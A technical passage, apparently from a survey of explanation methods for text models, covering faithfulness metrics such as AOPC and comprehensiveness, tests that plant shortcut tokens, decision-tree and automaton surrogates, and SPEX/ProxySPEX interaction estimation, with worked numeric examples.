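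AOPC is also a poor way to compare models. If a classifier condemns a review on the strength of any one of three words, deleting one of them barely changes its output, however good the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest attainable scores depend on the model, which undermines the cross-model comparisons in many influential papers. Its remedy is to rescale:

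$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

An AOPC of 0.25 between limits of 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.75, while an AOPC of 0.5 between limits of 0.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.5. Finding the limits requires searching through the orders in which words could be deleted, which takes a lot of computation.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two faithfulness measures in ERASER treat an explanation as a set of words $r$ picked from the text $x$. One removes those words and the other removes everything else:

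$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, though some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Suppose a model gives the review "the soup was bland and tasteless" a 0.98 probability of being negative, and an explanation picks only "bland". Without that word, the probability is still 0.95 because "tasteless" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.03. With only that word, the probability is 0.96, so sufficiency is 0.02. If the explanation picks both words and the probability without them is 0.50, comprehensiveness rises to 0.48. High comprehensiveness requires picking all the cues that could substitute for each other, even when one strong cue is enough for good sufficiency.

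An explanation that picked the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so the number of words it can pick has to be fixed in advance. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset, or averaged the score over the five percentages they used for AOPC.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that these scores can depend very little on the explanation. They trained a detector to distinguish ordinary texts, the words an explanation had picked, and the text left after removing those words, and wrapped it around an existing classifier. Ordinary texts went to the classifier as before. The wrapper returned full confidence in the predicted label for picked words and zero confidence for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of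 attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best genuine method, LIME, scored 0.38 without it.

Although nobody is likely to build such a wrapper by accident, the experiment shows that two models can agree on every real review and still get very different faithfulness scores, because the scores depend on outputs for fragments that no reviewer would write. This is the form of the out-of-distribution problem that Hsia and colleagues describe, and it affects the faithfulness metric as well as the explanation.

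Researchers still use both measures on large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, for example, applies them to six models. When the output is prose, there is no class probability to track. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead prompts the model again, with only the selected sentences or with everything except them. A separate classifier then checks whether the new text still implies the original statement. In tests on biographies, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because a model can supply the missing facts from its training. If it learned a politician's birthplace in training, deleting the sentence that states it may change nothing, even if the model used that sentence the first time.

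### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to rely on something they chose. Bastings and colleagues did this with BERT and with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. They added two invented tokens, "#0" and "#1", to two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and tested three shortcuts:

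- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labelled each copy by the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. The trained models then labelled at least 99.7% of new shortcut texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than guessing. Nothing else in those texts could have produced the correct labels, so a faithful explanation should rank the planted tokens highest.

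Precision is the share of the top $k$ tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one planted token first and the other 26th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 26. The table gives the precision on short film reviews. "Gradient length" is the length of a token's gradient vector.

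| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT but usually found only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method's success on one type of model is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another. This matters to black-box analysts because they may not know what type of model they are querying.

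LIME, the only method in the table that needs no access to the model's internals, was steadier, but its precision depended on its settings. With BERT, its precision for the ordered pair in long reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 masks to 0.70 with 1,000. For the token in context in short reviews, it was 0.88 when BERT's token for unknown words replaced the removed words and 0.62 when the mask token did. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token works less well because it does not occur when BERT learns the classification task.

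These results also conflict with the deletion tests. In those tests, Chen and colleagues found that LIME was the worst of seven methods for explaining BERT on short film reviews, with an AOPC of 0.134 against 0.479 for the best. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement, but at least one of the two tests is a bad guide to how well LIME works in general.

The invented tokens fully determined the label, whereas real influences are usually partial. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names instead and used GPT-2, an early generative language model. They put one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set in all. GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the name planted in negative ones.

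Eshuijs and colleagues tested the explanations on 1,000 positive reviews by comparing the score of the bad actor's name with that of a random name in the same place. This is a stricter test than checking whether the planted name ranks high, because a method that gives every name a high score gets no credit. LIME separated the two sets of scores about as well as a new method that reads GPT-2's attention, and better than integrated gradients did. The attention method left a wider gap between the averages, relative to the spread of the scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. It also needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME, but it requires access to the model's weights.

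*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested six newer models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. The prompt contained ten worked examples, of which nine were ambiguous and one identified the rule. For example, "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" can only mean "add two letters". An explanation passes if it gives the deciding example the highest score.

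Erasing one example at a time worked best overall. Ye and colleagues expected this because they had designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the deciding example. But for the smallest Gemma-2 model, erasure picked the right example in 92% of cases on the adding task and only 56% on another, where the rule was either "copy the letter in a certain position" or "copy the odd one out". Without the deciding example, the model almost always used the position rule. That rule was correct half the time, and in those cases deleting the example barely changed the answer. A method that found the example whenever it mattered and guessed otherwise would score about 55%.

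Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of erasure, but the explanation they assume to be correct may be wrong. If the model would have made the same prediction without the deciding example, a low score correctly reflects how little the prediction depended on it. A planted answer is reliable only to the extent that evidence shows the model uses it, so the checks that Bastings and colleagues ran on their models are essential.

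The same idea can test the measures themselves. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models to produce pairs of written explanations, one faithful and one not, and checked whether existing measures scored the faithful one higher. All of the measures often failed to beat a random baseline. These measures were for prose explanations, so the result does not apply directly to word scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a measure tracks faithfulness just because it is named for it. According to Saha and colleagues, participants at a 2025 workshop on explaining search systems generally agreed that their field had no definitive way to evaluate explanations.

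### Testing the groups in a phrase hierarchy

Word-level measures cannot test the main claim of a phrase hierarchy, which is that certain words belong together. Chen and colleagues calculated the AOPC of their hierarchies using only the scores of the single words at the bottom, so any other grouping of those words would have given the same result.

They therefore introduced the cohesion score. It takes the highest-scoring phrase out of the sentence and puts its words back one at a time at random positions. For "waste of good" in "a waste of good performance", one result might be "good a of performance waste". They do this $Q = 100$ times per sentence and average the fall in probability:

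$$\text{Cohesion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Bigl[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \bar x_i^{(q)})\Bigr]$$

Here $\bar x_i^{(q)}$ is the $q$-th scattered version. If the original probability is 0.90 and two scatterings give 0.80 and 0.60, the score is 0.20. For an LSTM on short film reviews, Chen and colleagues' hierarchies scored 0.020, compared with 0.015 for an earlier method that builds its hierarchy from the bottom up. On longer reviews, the scores were 0.050 and 0.038.

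The cohesion score measures how much a phrase's word order matters to the model, rather than how much its words interact. A model that ignored word order but treated "not" and "bad" together as praise would have a strong interaction between them and a cohesion score of zero. Chen and colleagues' own method scored 0.124 for BERT and 0.016 for a convolutional network on the same reviews, a difference they attribute to BERT's greater sensitivity to context. The score also favors long phrases, because scattering more words disrupts the rest of the sentence more. Without a random phrase of the same length for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to the grouping. The score covers only one phrase per sentence, not the whole tree.

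A more direct test uses held-out masks. An analyst could add one term to a linear surrogate for the joint effect of each group in the hierarchy, then check whether $R^2$ on these masks rises more than it does with the same number of randomly chosen groups of neighbouring words. For "not bad", which has only one possible group, the extra term raises $R^2$ from 0.45 to 1.

Planting a phrase would give researchers a known correct grouping to compare with the hierarchy's. Bastings and colleagues did not test methods that account for interactions, but they mention sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means little by itself. After planting a phrase like this, a researcher could check whether the hierarchy joins its words to each other before joining any of them to the rest of the sentence. Precision would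 be perfect even if the tree put the words on separate branches, as long as they ranked highest.

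## Decision trees trained to imitate a text model

Decision-tree surrogates, which imitate a model through yes/no questions, are much older than today's text models. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that submits inputs to a trained neural network and grows a tree to match its outputs. It uses nothing else from the network, so it would work on any classifier that accepts queries.

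For a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, the basic procedure goes like this:

1. Collect texts. A global explanation needs reviews from a corpus, and a local one needs altered copies of a single review.
2. Query the model on each text and record its label. The true label plays no part, because the tree should reproduce the model's mistakes too.
3. Describe each text by yes/no features, such as whether it contains "bland".
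4. Try every feature as the first question and keep the one that best separates the labels.
5. Repeat step 4 within each of the two groups. Stop when a group has almost only one label or the tree reaches its size limit.
6. To explain a prediction, follow the text from the top of the tree to a leaf and list the answers on the way.

In step 4, TREPAN measures separation with the gain ratio, which is based on entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of negative labels. Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with a single label. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 reviews negative. "Bland" occurs in 20 reviews, 18 of them negative, which leaves 32 negatives among the other 80. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is $0.2 \times 0.47 + 0.8 \times 0.97 = 0.87$, so splitting on "bland" lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.87, a gain of 0.13.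 Dividing this gain by the entropy of the 20/80 split, 0.72, gives a gain ratio of 0.18.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step without checking whether another would lead to a better tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that greedy tree-growing is only a heuristic. Exact optimization can find the best tree under stated limits, but it takes a lot of computation on large problems.

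### Asking the model for more labels

Ordinary tree-growing runs out of examples as the tree gets deeper. If every question halves the group, 10,000 reviews shrink to about ten per node after ten levels, too few to choose the next question well. At each node, TREPAN makes up for this shortage by generating new inputs that match all the answers on the path so far and having the network label them. It fills in the remaining features at random, with each value as likely as it is in the training data. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

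TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. It expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A node that receives 30% of inputs and agrees on 90% of them scores 0.03. It goes ahead of a node that receives 5% and agrees on 60%, which scores 0.02.

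A question can combine several conditions in an *m-of-n* test, for example whether a review contains at least two of "bland", "cold" and "slow". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and looks for additions that raise the gain ratio. It stops expanding a node once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it have the same label. In the experiments, the whole tree could have at most 15 questions.

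TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four datasets, which covered heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two DNA tasks. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the true labels. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees got 81.8% right, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree algorithm. But a tree can predict the true labels well without imitating the network as closely. In one of the DNA tasks, the tree matched the true label in 87.6% of cases and the network's label in only 85.7%.

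None of these datasets contained ordinary prose, and TREPAN's random draws are poorly suited to it. Drawing each word independently produces a set of words, which someone must still arrange into a text before the model can label it. One advantage is that if "Oscar" and "superb" always occur together in the corpus, independent sampling separates them, so the model's answers can show which one matters.

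### What the second split adds

When the model returns scores instead of labels, each leaf predicts the average score of its texts, and the best question is the one that leaves the smallest squared errors. For "not bad", always predicting the average of the four scores left squared errors of 4.68. A split on "not" puts the two scores without that word, 0 and −2, in one leaf, with an average of −1, and the two scores with it, −0.2 and 1, in the other, with an average of 0.4. The squared errors become

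$$(0+1)^2 + (-2+1)^2 + (-0.2-0.4)^2 + (1-0.4)^2 = 2.72$$

so $R^2 = 1 - 2.72/4.68 = 0.42$. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Surrogate | Squared errors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 4.68 | 0% |
| One split on "bad" | 4.52 | 3% |
| One split on "not" | 2.72 | 42% |
| Linear fit with a constant | 2.56 | 45% |
| Split on "not", then on "bad" | 0 | 100% |

The greedy procedure therefore splits on "not" first. One split fits slightly worse than the linear model, and the second level removes all the remaining error. The full tree would fit any four scores exactly, because it has one leaf for each of the four masks. Its advantage is that the difference between its branches shows the interaction.

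Greedy splitting can also miss an interaction altogether. Suppose the score is 1 when exactly one of the two words is present and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word would leave an average of ½ in both leaves and explain nothing. An algorithm that stops when no split helps would therefore make no splits, although a tree with two levels would fit the scores perfectly.

### One tree for several classes

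LIME fits a separate linear function for each class, and the explanations for two classes may rest on different words or point in different directions. Sokol and Flach (2025), in *LIMETREE*, instead fit one regression tree to masked copies of the input, with a probability for every class of interest in each leaf. For a customer's message, a leaf might predict 0.7 for "returns", 0.2 for "billing" and 0.1 for "delivery" when "refund" is present and "late" is absent. The algorithm adds splits until this loss falls below a chosen level:

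$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_z \pi(z)} \sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl(f_c(z) - g_c(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f_c$ and $g_c$ are the model's and the tree's probabilities for class $c$, and $\pi(z)$ again gives more weight to lightly edited copies. The factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

The method has two fidelity guarantees. Both require the model to be deterministic and each mask to correspond to exactly one altered input, as it does when masking deletes words. The stronger guarantee is that a tree with a separate leaf for every mask matches the model on all of them. Such a tree needs $2^d$ leaves for $d$ tokens, which is 1,024 for ten words and over a billion for thirty, and it is a lookup table of answers the analyst has already collected.

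A tree of any size can meet the weaker guarantee. For each leaf, the procedure finds the mask that reaches it by removing the fewest words, then sets the leaf's value to the model's output on that mask. In the tree for "not bad" that splits only on "not", the leaf for masks without "not" changes from −1 to −2, the model's score for "bad" alone, because the only other mask in that leaf removes both words. The other leaf changes from 0.4 to 1, the score of the full text. The tree now matches the model exactly on "not bad" and on "bad" alone, but its errors on the other two masks grow, and its $R^2$ falls from 0.42 to −0.16.

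Sokol and Flach tested the method on three image collections and two tables of measurements, but not on text. At two-thirds of its maximum depth, the basic tree was more faithful than LIME. But comparing the tree's depth with the number of LIME's weights makes the tree look simpler than it is. For a photograph cut into eight segments, LIME has eight weights, while a tree at two-thirds of its maximum depth has about five levels and up to 32 leaves.

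In a pilot study, eight people used LIME and the tree to predict how the presence of one object in a picture would affect the model's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, even though all eight rated it difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the results may differ for text because a sentence may be easier or harder to follow than a picture.

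### Softening the splits

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, keep LIME's sampling but use a different tree as the surrogate. They grow a greedy tree and convert it into a small neural network with the same structure. They replace each hard threshold with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets how sharp the split is. Gradient descent then adjusts all the splits together, which can correct some of the greedy choices.

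They tested it on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the black box. These are the $R^2$ values for four of them:

| Dataset | Linear | Greedy tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the greedy tree on all eight datasets, but the linear function did best on Ames Housing. A tree approximates a straight slope with a series of steps, so it is a poor choice where the model behaves almost linearly. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs. On Digits, their average similarity was 0.816, compared with 0.961 for the greedy tree's.

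Bouyahia and Kalogeratos leave text to future work, and I would not expect all of the gain to carry over.

 A soft split makes most difference to a measurement that lies close to a threshold, whereas a word is either present or absent.

### Vocabulary, depth and word order

Craven and Shavlik's datasets had between 13 and 64 features. A collection of reviews may contain 20,000 different words, most of them rare, and a rare word can match a label by chance. If half the reviews are negative, a word that occurs in five reviews has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in negative ones. Among 2,000 such words, about 60 would seem to predict a negative label perfectly even if the model ignored them all.

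Rare words also make trees deep. A tree that splits on single words needs separate tests for "bland", "tasteless" and "insipid", and each test picks out only a handful of reviews. The path for an ordinary review becomes a long list of words it doesn't contain, which gives a reader little idea of what the model responded to. TREPAN's m-of-n tests help by combining the three synonyms in one test. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, fit better but have no single readable path. XSPELLS splits on latent numbers instead of words, but readers can't interpret those numbers.

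Sokol and Flach are less worried about tree depth. A rule about masks cannot have more conditions than the text has tokens, and an analyst can display it as the original text with some words missing. This works for a short sentence, but a 300-word review could end up full of gaps. Sokol and Flach also concede that a rule does not show how each condition affects the prediction.

A decision tree that tests only whether words are present cannot capture word order, however large it grows. It must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same prediction because they contain the same three words. Testing for pairs of neighbouring words separates them, since only the first contains "not bad". But a vocabulary of 20,000 words can form 400 million ordered pairs, and these tests still miss a negation that comes five words before the word it negates.

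### Questions written by a language model

Another way to shorten the tree is to split on meaning. Aug-Tree, one of the Aug-imodels published in 2023, grows a tree on words and phrases, then has a language model suggest phrases similar to the one chosen at each split. It keeps the suggestions that improve the split, and the finished tree runs without the language model. Tree Prompting, from the same year, makes each node a prompt, and the language model's answer determines the next prompt.

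*ACT* (2025), short for Agentic Classification Tree, places a yes/no question in ordinary language at each node, such as "Does the reviewer complain about the food?" A language model answers the question for every text that reaches the node, and the answer determines which branch the text takes. The example question covers "bland", "tasteless" and "I fed it to the dog", and the language model processes the words in order. The search for each question starts from a neutral, generic one.

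All three methods learn a task from labelled texts, so their accuracy on that task does not measure how well they would explain another model. To use one as a surrogate, an analyst has to train it on the black box's outputs instead of the true labels, then measure how closely it agrees with the black box. Running 1,000 reviews through four levels of questions takes 4,000 calls to the language model, not counting calls for questions that the search rejected. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only 66% of reviews get four correct answers.

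A split on a concept also doesn't show that the concept caused the model's prediction. The model may label reviews that complain about food as negative because of the word "bland", or because unhappy diners also complain about the service. Distinguishing these explanations requires editing the reviews and checking whether the labels change.

*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) tests a related surrogate that imitates language models. The surrogate compares each sentence of a text with 10 to 100 prototypes, which are typical sentences found by clustering the training data. A hotel review might match one prototype about cleanliness and another about service. Across four language models and four datasets, the surrogate agreed with the model's classification 89.58% of the time on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was 97% to 99% on hotel reviews and 84% to 86% on consumer complaints,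 depending on the encoder that turned sentences into numbers.

This is encouraging for sentence-sized features but is only indirect evidence for trees. Wei and colleagues use a linear classifier in the method they describe and mention a decision tree as one possible final step. In their experiments, they also weighted words using gradients from inside the language models. They suggest SHAP as an alternative that would need only queries.

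### Automata that read words in order

A finite automaton accounts for word order by reading a text one token at a time and moving between a fixed number of states. The table shows a toy automaton for sentiment. Words other than the three listed leave the state unchanged, and the final state gives the label.

| Current state | After "good" | After "bad" | After "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | positive | negative | negated |
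| Positive | positive | negative | negated |
| Negative | positive | negative | negated |
| Negated | negative | positive | negated |

The automaton passes through the positive and negated states on "Good, not bad" and ends in positive, while "Bad, not good" takes it through negative and negated and back to negative. A tree of word-presence tests cannot distinguish these two texts because they contain the same words.

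Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* can build such a table from queries. It assigns two beginnings of a text to the same state if every ending tried so far gives them the same label. In the toy example, "good" and "not bad" share a state. "Not" needs a different one, because "not bad" is positive while "good bad" is negative. When the table is complete, L* needs either confirmation that it is correct or a text on which it fails, which it uses to add states.

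A black box can label texts, but it cannot confirm that a model learned from those labels is correct. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L* to recurrent neural networks, which also read text in sequence, and used the networks' internal states to search for inputs on which the learned automaton and the network disagreed. Someone without access to those states would have to test many texts instead. The researchers worked mainly with artificial languages with small alphabets. One network recognized simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on its training and test data, but the search still found strings that it misclassified.

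Automata solve the problem of word order but make the problem of vocabulary worse. The toy table has 12 entries, but a table for four states and a vocabulary of 20,000 words would need 80,000, and a model of real reviews would need far more than four states.

### Perfect agreement on a finite dataset

One argument for trees is that they can match any classifier on a finite dataset. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that some decision tree always gives the same label as the classifier on every item. If the dataset contains $m$ different combinations of features, a tree with at most $m - 1$ questions can give each combination its own leaf, labelled with the classifier's output.

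The theorem holds only if the features distinguish the texts that the model labels differently. If the features record only which words are present, "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same features, so no tree using them can match a model that gives the two texts different labels. When the condition is met, the theorem applies to every classifier, even one that assigns labels by tossing a coin. A tree with up to 9,999 questions could match such a classifier on 10,000 reviews but would agree with it on only about half of new ones. Perfect agreement on the texts used to grow the tree is therefore no evidence that the tree has captured how the model works.

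Amgoud and colleagues give a small example of how the explanations go wrong. A classifier has two yes/no features and returns 1 when exactly one of them is present. The dataset contains only two inputs, one with neither feature and one with just the second. A tree that tests only the second feature reproduces both labels, and its explanation for the first input's 0 is that the second feature is absent. But the classifier returns 1 for an input with only the first feature, even though that input also lacks the second.

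Even a sensible-looking tree can give explanations that the dataset can't confirm. Amgoud and colleagues built a tree for a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a classifier that labels them all correctly. The tree matched every label, and its explanation for labelling the antelope a mammal was only that it gives milk. By that rule, a milk-giving animal with feathers would also be a mammal. The dataset contains no such animal, so it can't show whether the classifier would label one a mammal. When they required an explanation that did not conflict with any other explanation valid on the dataset, the antelope's grew to 14 features.

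Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among surrogates that fit the data is essentially arbitrary. Vidal and Ferry discuss a more general form of the problem, the Rashomon effect, in which models with nearly the same accuracy rely on different features. If "Oscar" and "superb" always occur together, one tree can split on "Oscar" and another on "superb", with identical predictions on every review in the corpus. The two trees explain the text model differently. Deleting one word at a time and querying the model again would show which explanation is right, but collecting more reviews of the same kind would not.

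An analyst can test a path in the tree by generating new reviews that satisfy all its conditions and vary in everything else. If the model gives 300 such reviews, drawn at random, the label that the tree predicts, the analyst can be 95% confident that the model disagrees with the tree on less than 1% of reviews generated this way ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This bound does not apply to reviews from other sources, which may contain words that the generator never produced.

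## Boosted trees as stand-ins for large language models

SPEX's successor ProxySPEX and the newer ProxySHAP fit boosted trees to a model's scores on masked copies of one text, then calculate from the trees which tokens interact and how strongly. The user sees only the interactions, so it doesn't matter that several hundred trees are too many for anyone to read.

Gradient boosting starts by predicting the average score for every mask. It then repeatedly fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. For "not bad", the average is −0.3, and the errors are 0.3 with neither word, 0.1 with "not", −1.7 with "bad" and 1.3 with both. A tree with two levels reproduces these errors exactly. If the algorithm adds a tenth of each tree's output, every tree removes a tenth of the remaining error, and less than 1% is left after 44 trees. Small steps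 make the sum of the trees less likely to fit chance patterns in the masks.

The trees need more than one level. A sum of single-split trees is a linear function of the words, so its $R^2$ cannot exceed the 0.45 of the best linear fit. Capturing an interaction of three words requires a tree with at least three levels.

### Writing the scores as a sum of interactions

To read interactions out of the trees, ProxySPEX uses the Fourier transform of $f(S)$. This transform gives every group of tokens $T$ a coefficient $F(T)$, including single tokens and the empty group:

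$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S) \qquad\qquad f(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Here $|S \cap T|$ is the number of tokens in the group that the mask keeps. A term counts as positive if that number is even and negative if it is odd. The four scores for "not bad" were 0, −0.2, −2 and 1, which give these coefficients:

| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none (the constant) | (0 − 0.2 − 2 + 1) / 4 | −0.3 |
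| "not" | (0 + 0.2 − 2 − 1) / 4 | −0.7 |
| "bad" | (0 − 0.2 + 2 − 1) / 4 | 0.2 |
| "not" and "bad" | (0 + 0.2 + 2 + 1) / 4 | 0.8 |

A negative coefficient for a single word means the word raises the score, because keeping the word reverses the coefficient's sign. "Not" contributes +0.7 when present and −0.7 when absent, a difference of 1.4. The pair contributes +0.8 when both words or neither are present, and −0.8 when only one is. For the full text, the sum is −0.3 + 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, as expected. The interaction of 3.2 calculated earlier is four times the pair's coefficient.

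The square of each coefficient measures how much its group contributes to $R^2$. Leaving out the constant, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 1.17, which is the variance of the four scores. The pair accounts for 55% of this variance, so a surrogate without interactions can explain only the other 45%. An analyst can therefore tell from the list how much accuracy a shorter list would lose.

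*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley values depend only on groups with an odd number of tokens, so they do not reveal the pair's coefficient.

### SPEX: searching for a few large coefficients

A text of 100 tokens has about 79 million groups of five or fewer, far too many to estimate each group's coefficient separately. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX on the assumption that only a few coefficients are large and that those belong to small groups. A sparse Fourier transform can then find them without checking every group.

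SPEX chooses its masks so that a set of 256 sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and reveals only the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them. To find out which group of tokens a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with some tokens switched from kept to removed or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched tokens. Switching "never" alone would show whether "never" is in the group, but switching every token separately would take too many repeats. SPEX instead switches several at a time, in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, so the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

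Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model's answer depended on the familiar wording of the original puzzle. The interaction is a better clue than the word scores, but confirming this explanation would require rewording the puzzle and querying the model again.

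SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 tokens, which is expensive with a large model. It can also fail if many small interactions drive the output instead of a few large ones.

### ProxySPEX: using trees to save queries

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. Greedy tree-growing suits this pattern. For example, if "never" affects the score on its own, the algorithm can split on it. "Fails" then has a different effect in each branch, and the next split can capture this interaction.

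The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw masks at random, with each token as likely to stay as to go, and query the model on each. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review.
2. Fit boosted trees to the scores. Try trees with three levels, five levels or no limit, and between 500 and 5,000 of them. Keep the settings that best predict the scores of masks left out of the fitting.
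3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
4. Prune the list, keeping only the largest coefficients.
5. If it improves predictions on the left-out masks, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by fitting them directly to the model's scores.

Step 3 works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has only a constant, its prediction. Where a node splits on a word, the algorithm combines each group's coefficients from the two branches. Half their sum becomes the group's new coefficient, and half their difference (word absent minus word present) becomes the coefficient of the same group with the word added.

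For example, the tree for "not bad" splits on "not" and then on "bad". In the branch without "not", the leaves are 0 and −2, which gives a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "bad". In the branch with "not", the leaves are −0.2 and 1, which gives a constant of 0.4 and a coefficient of −0.6. Half the sum of the two constants is −0.3, the constant for the whole tree, and half their difference is −0.7, the coefficient for "not". The same operations on the two coefficients give 0.2 for "bad" and 0.8 for the interaction between the words. These values match the table. The coefficients of a sum of trees are the sums of their coefficients, so the algorithm can process hundreds of trees separately. None of this requires further queries to the model.

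A common implementation of step 4 keeps the smallest set of coefficients whose squares make up at least 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. In the toy example, it would drop "bad", whose coefficient of 0.2 contributes only 3% of that sum. The remaining coefficients still give an $R^2$ of 0.97.

### How well it worked

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and on 50 examples from each of three other datasets. DistilBERT is a small version of BERT, and CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption.

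| Task | Model | Units masked | Units per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA: questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | Llama | sentences | 64–128 |
| DROP: questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | Llama | words | 256–512 |
| MS-COCO: matching images to captions | CLIP | image patches and words | 60–85 |

The paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix names one with 3 billion.

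ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$ on film reviews and image captions. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Queries to a larger model take longer, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

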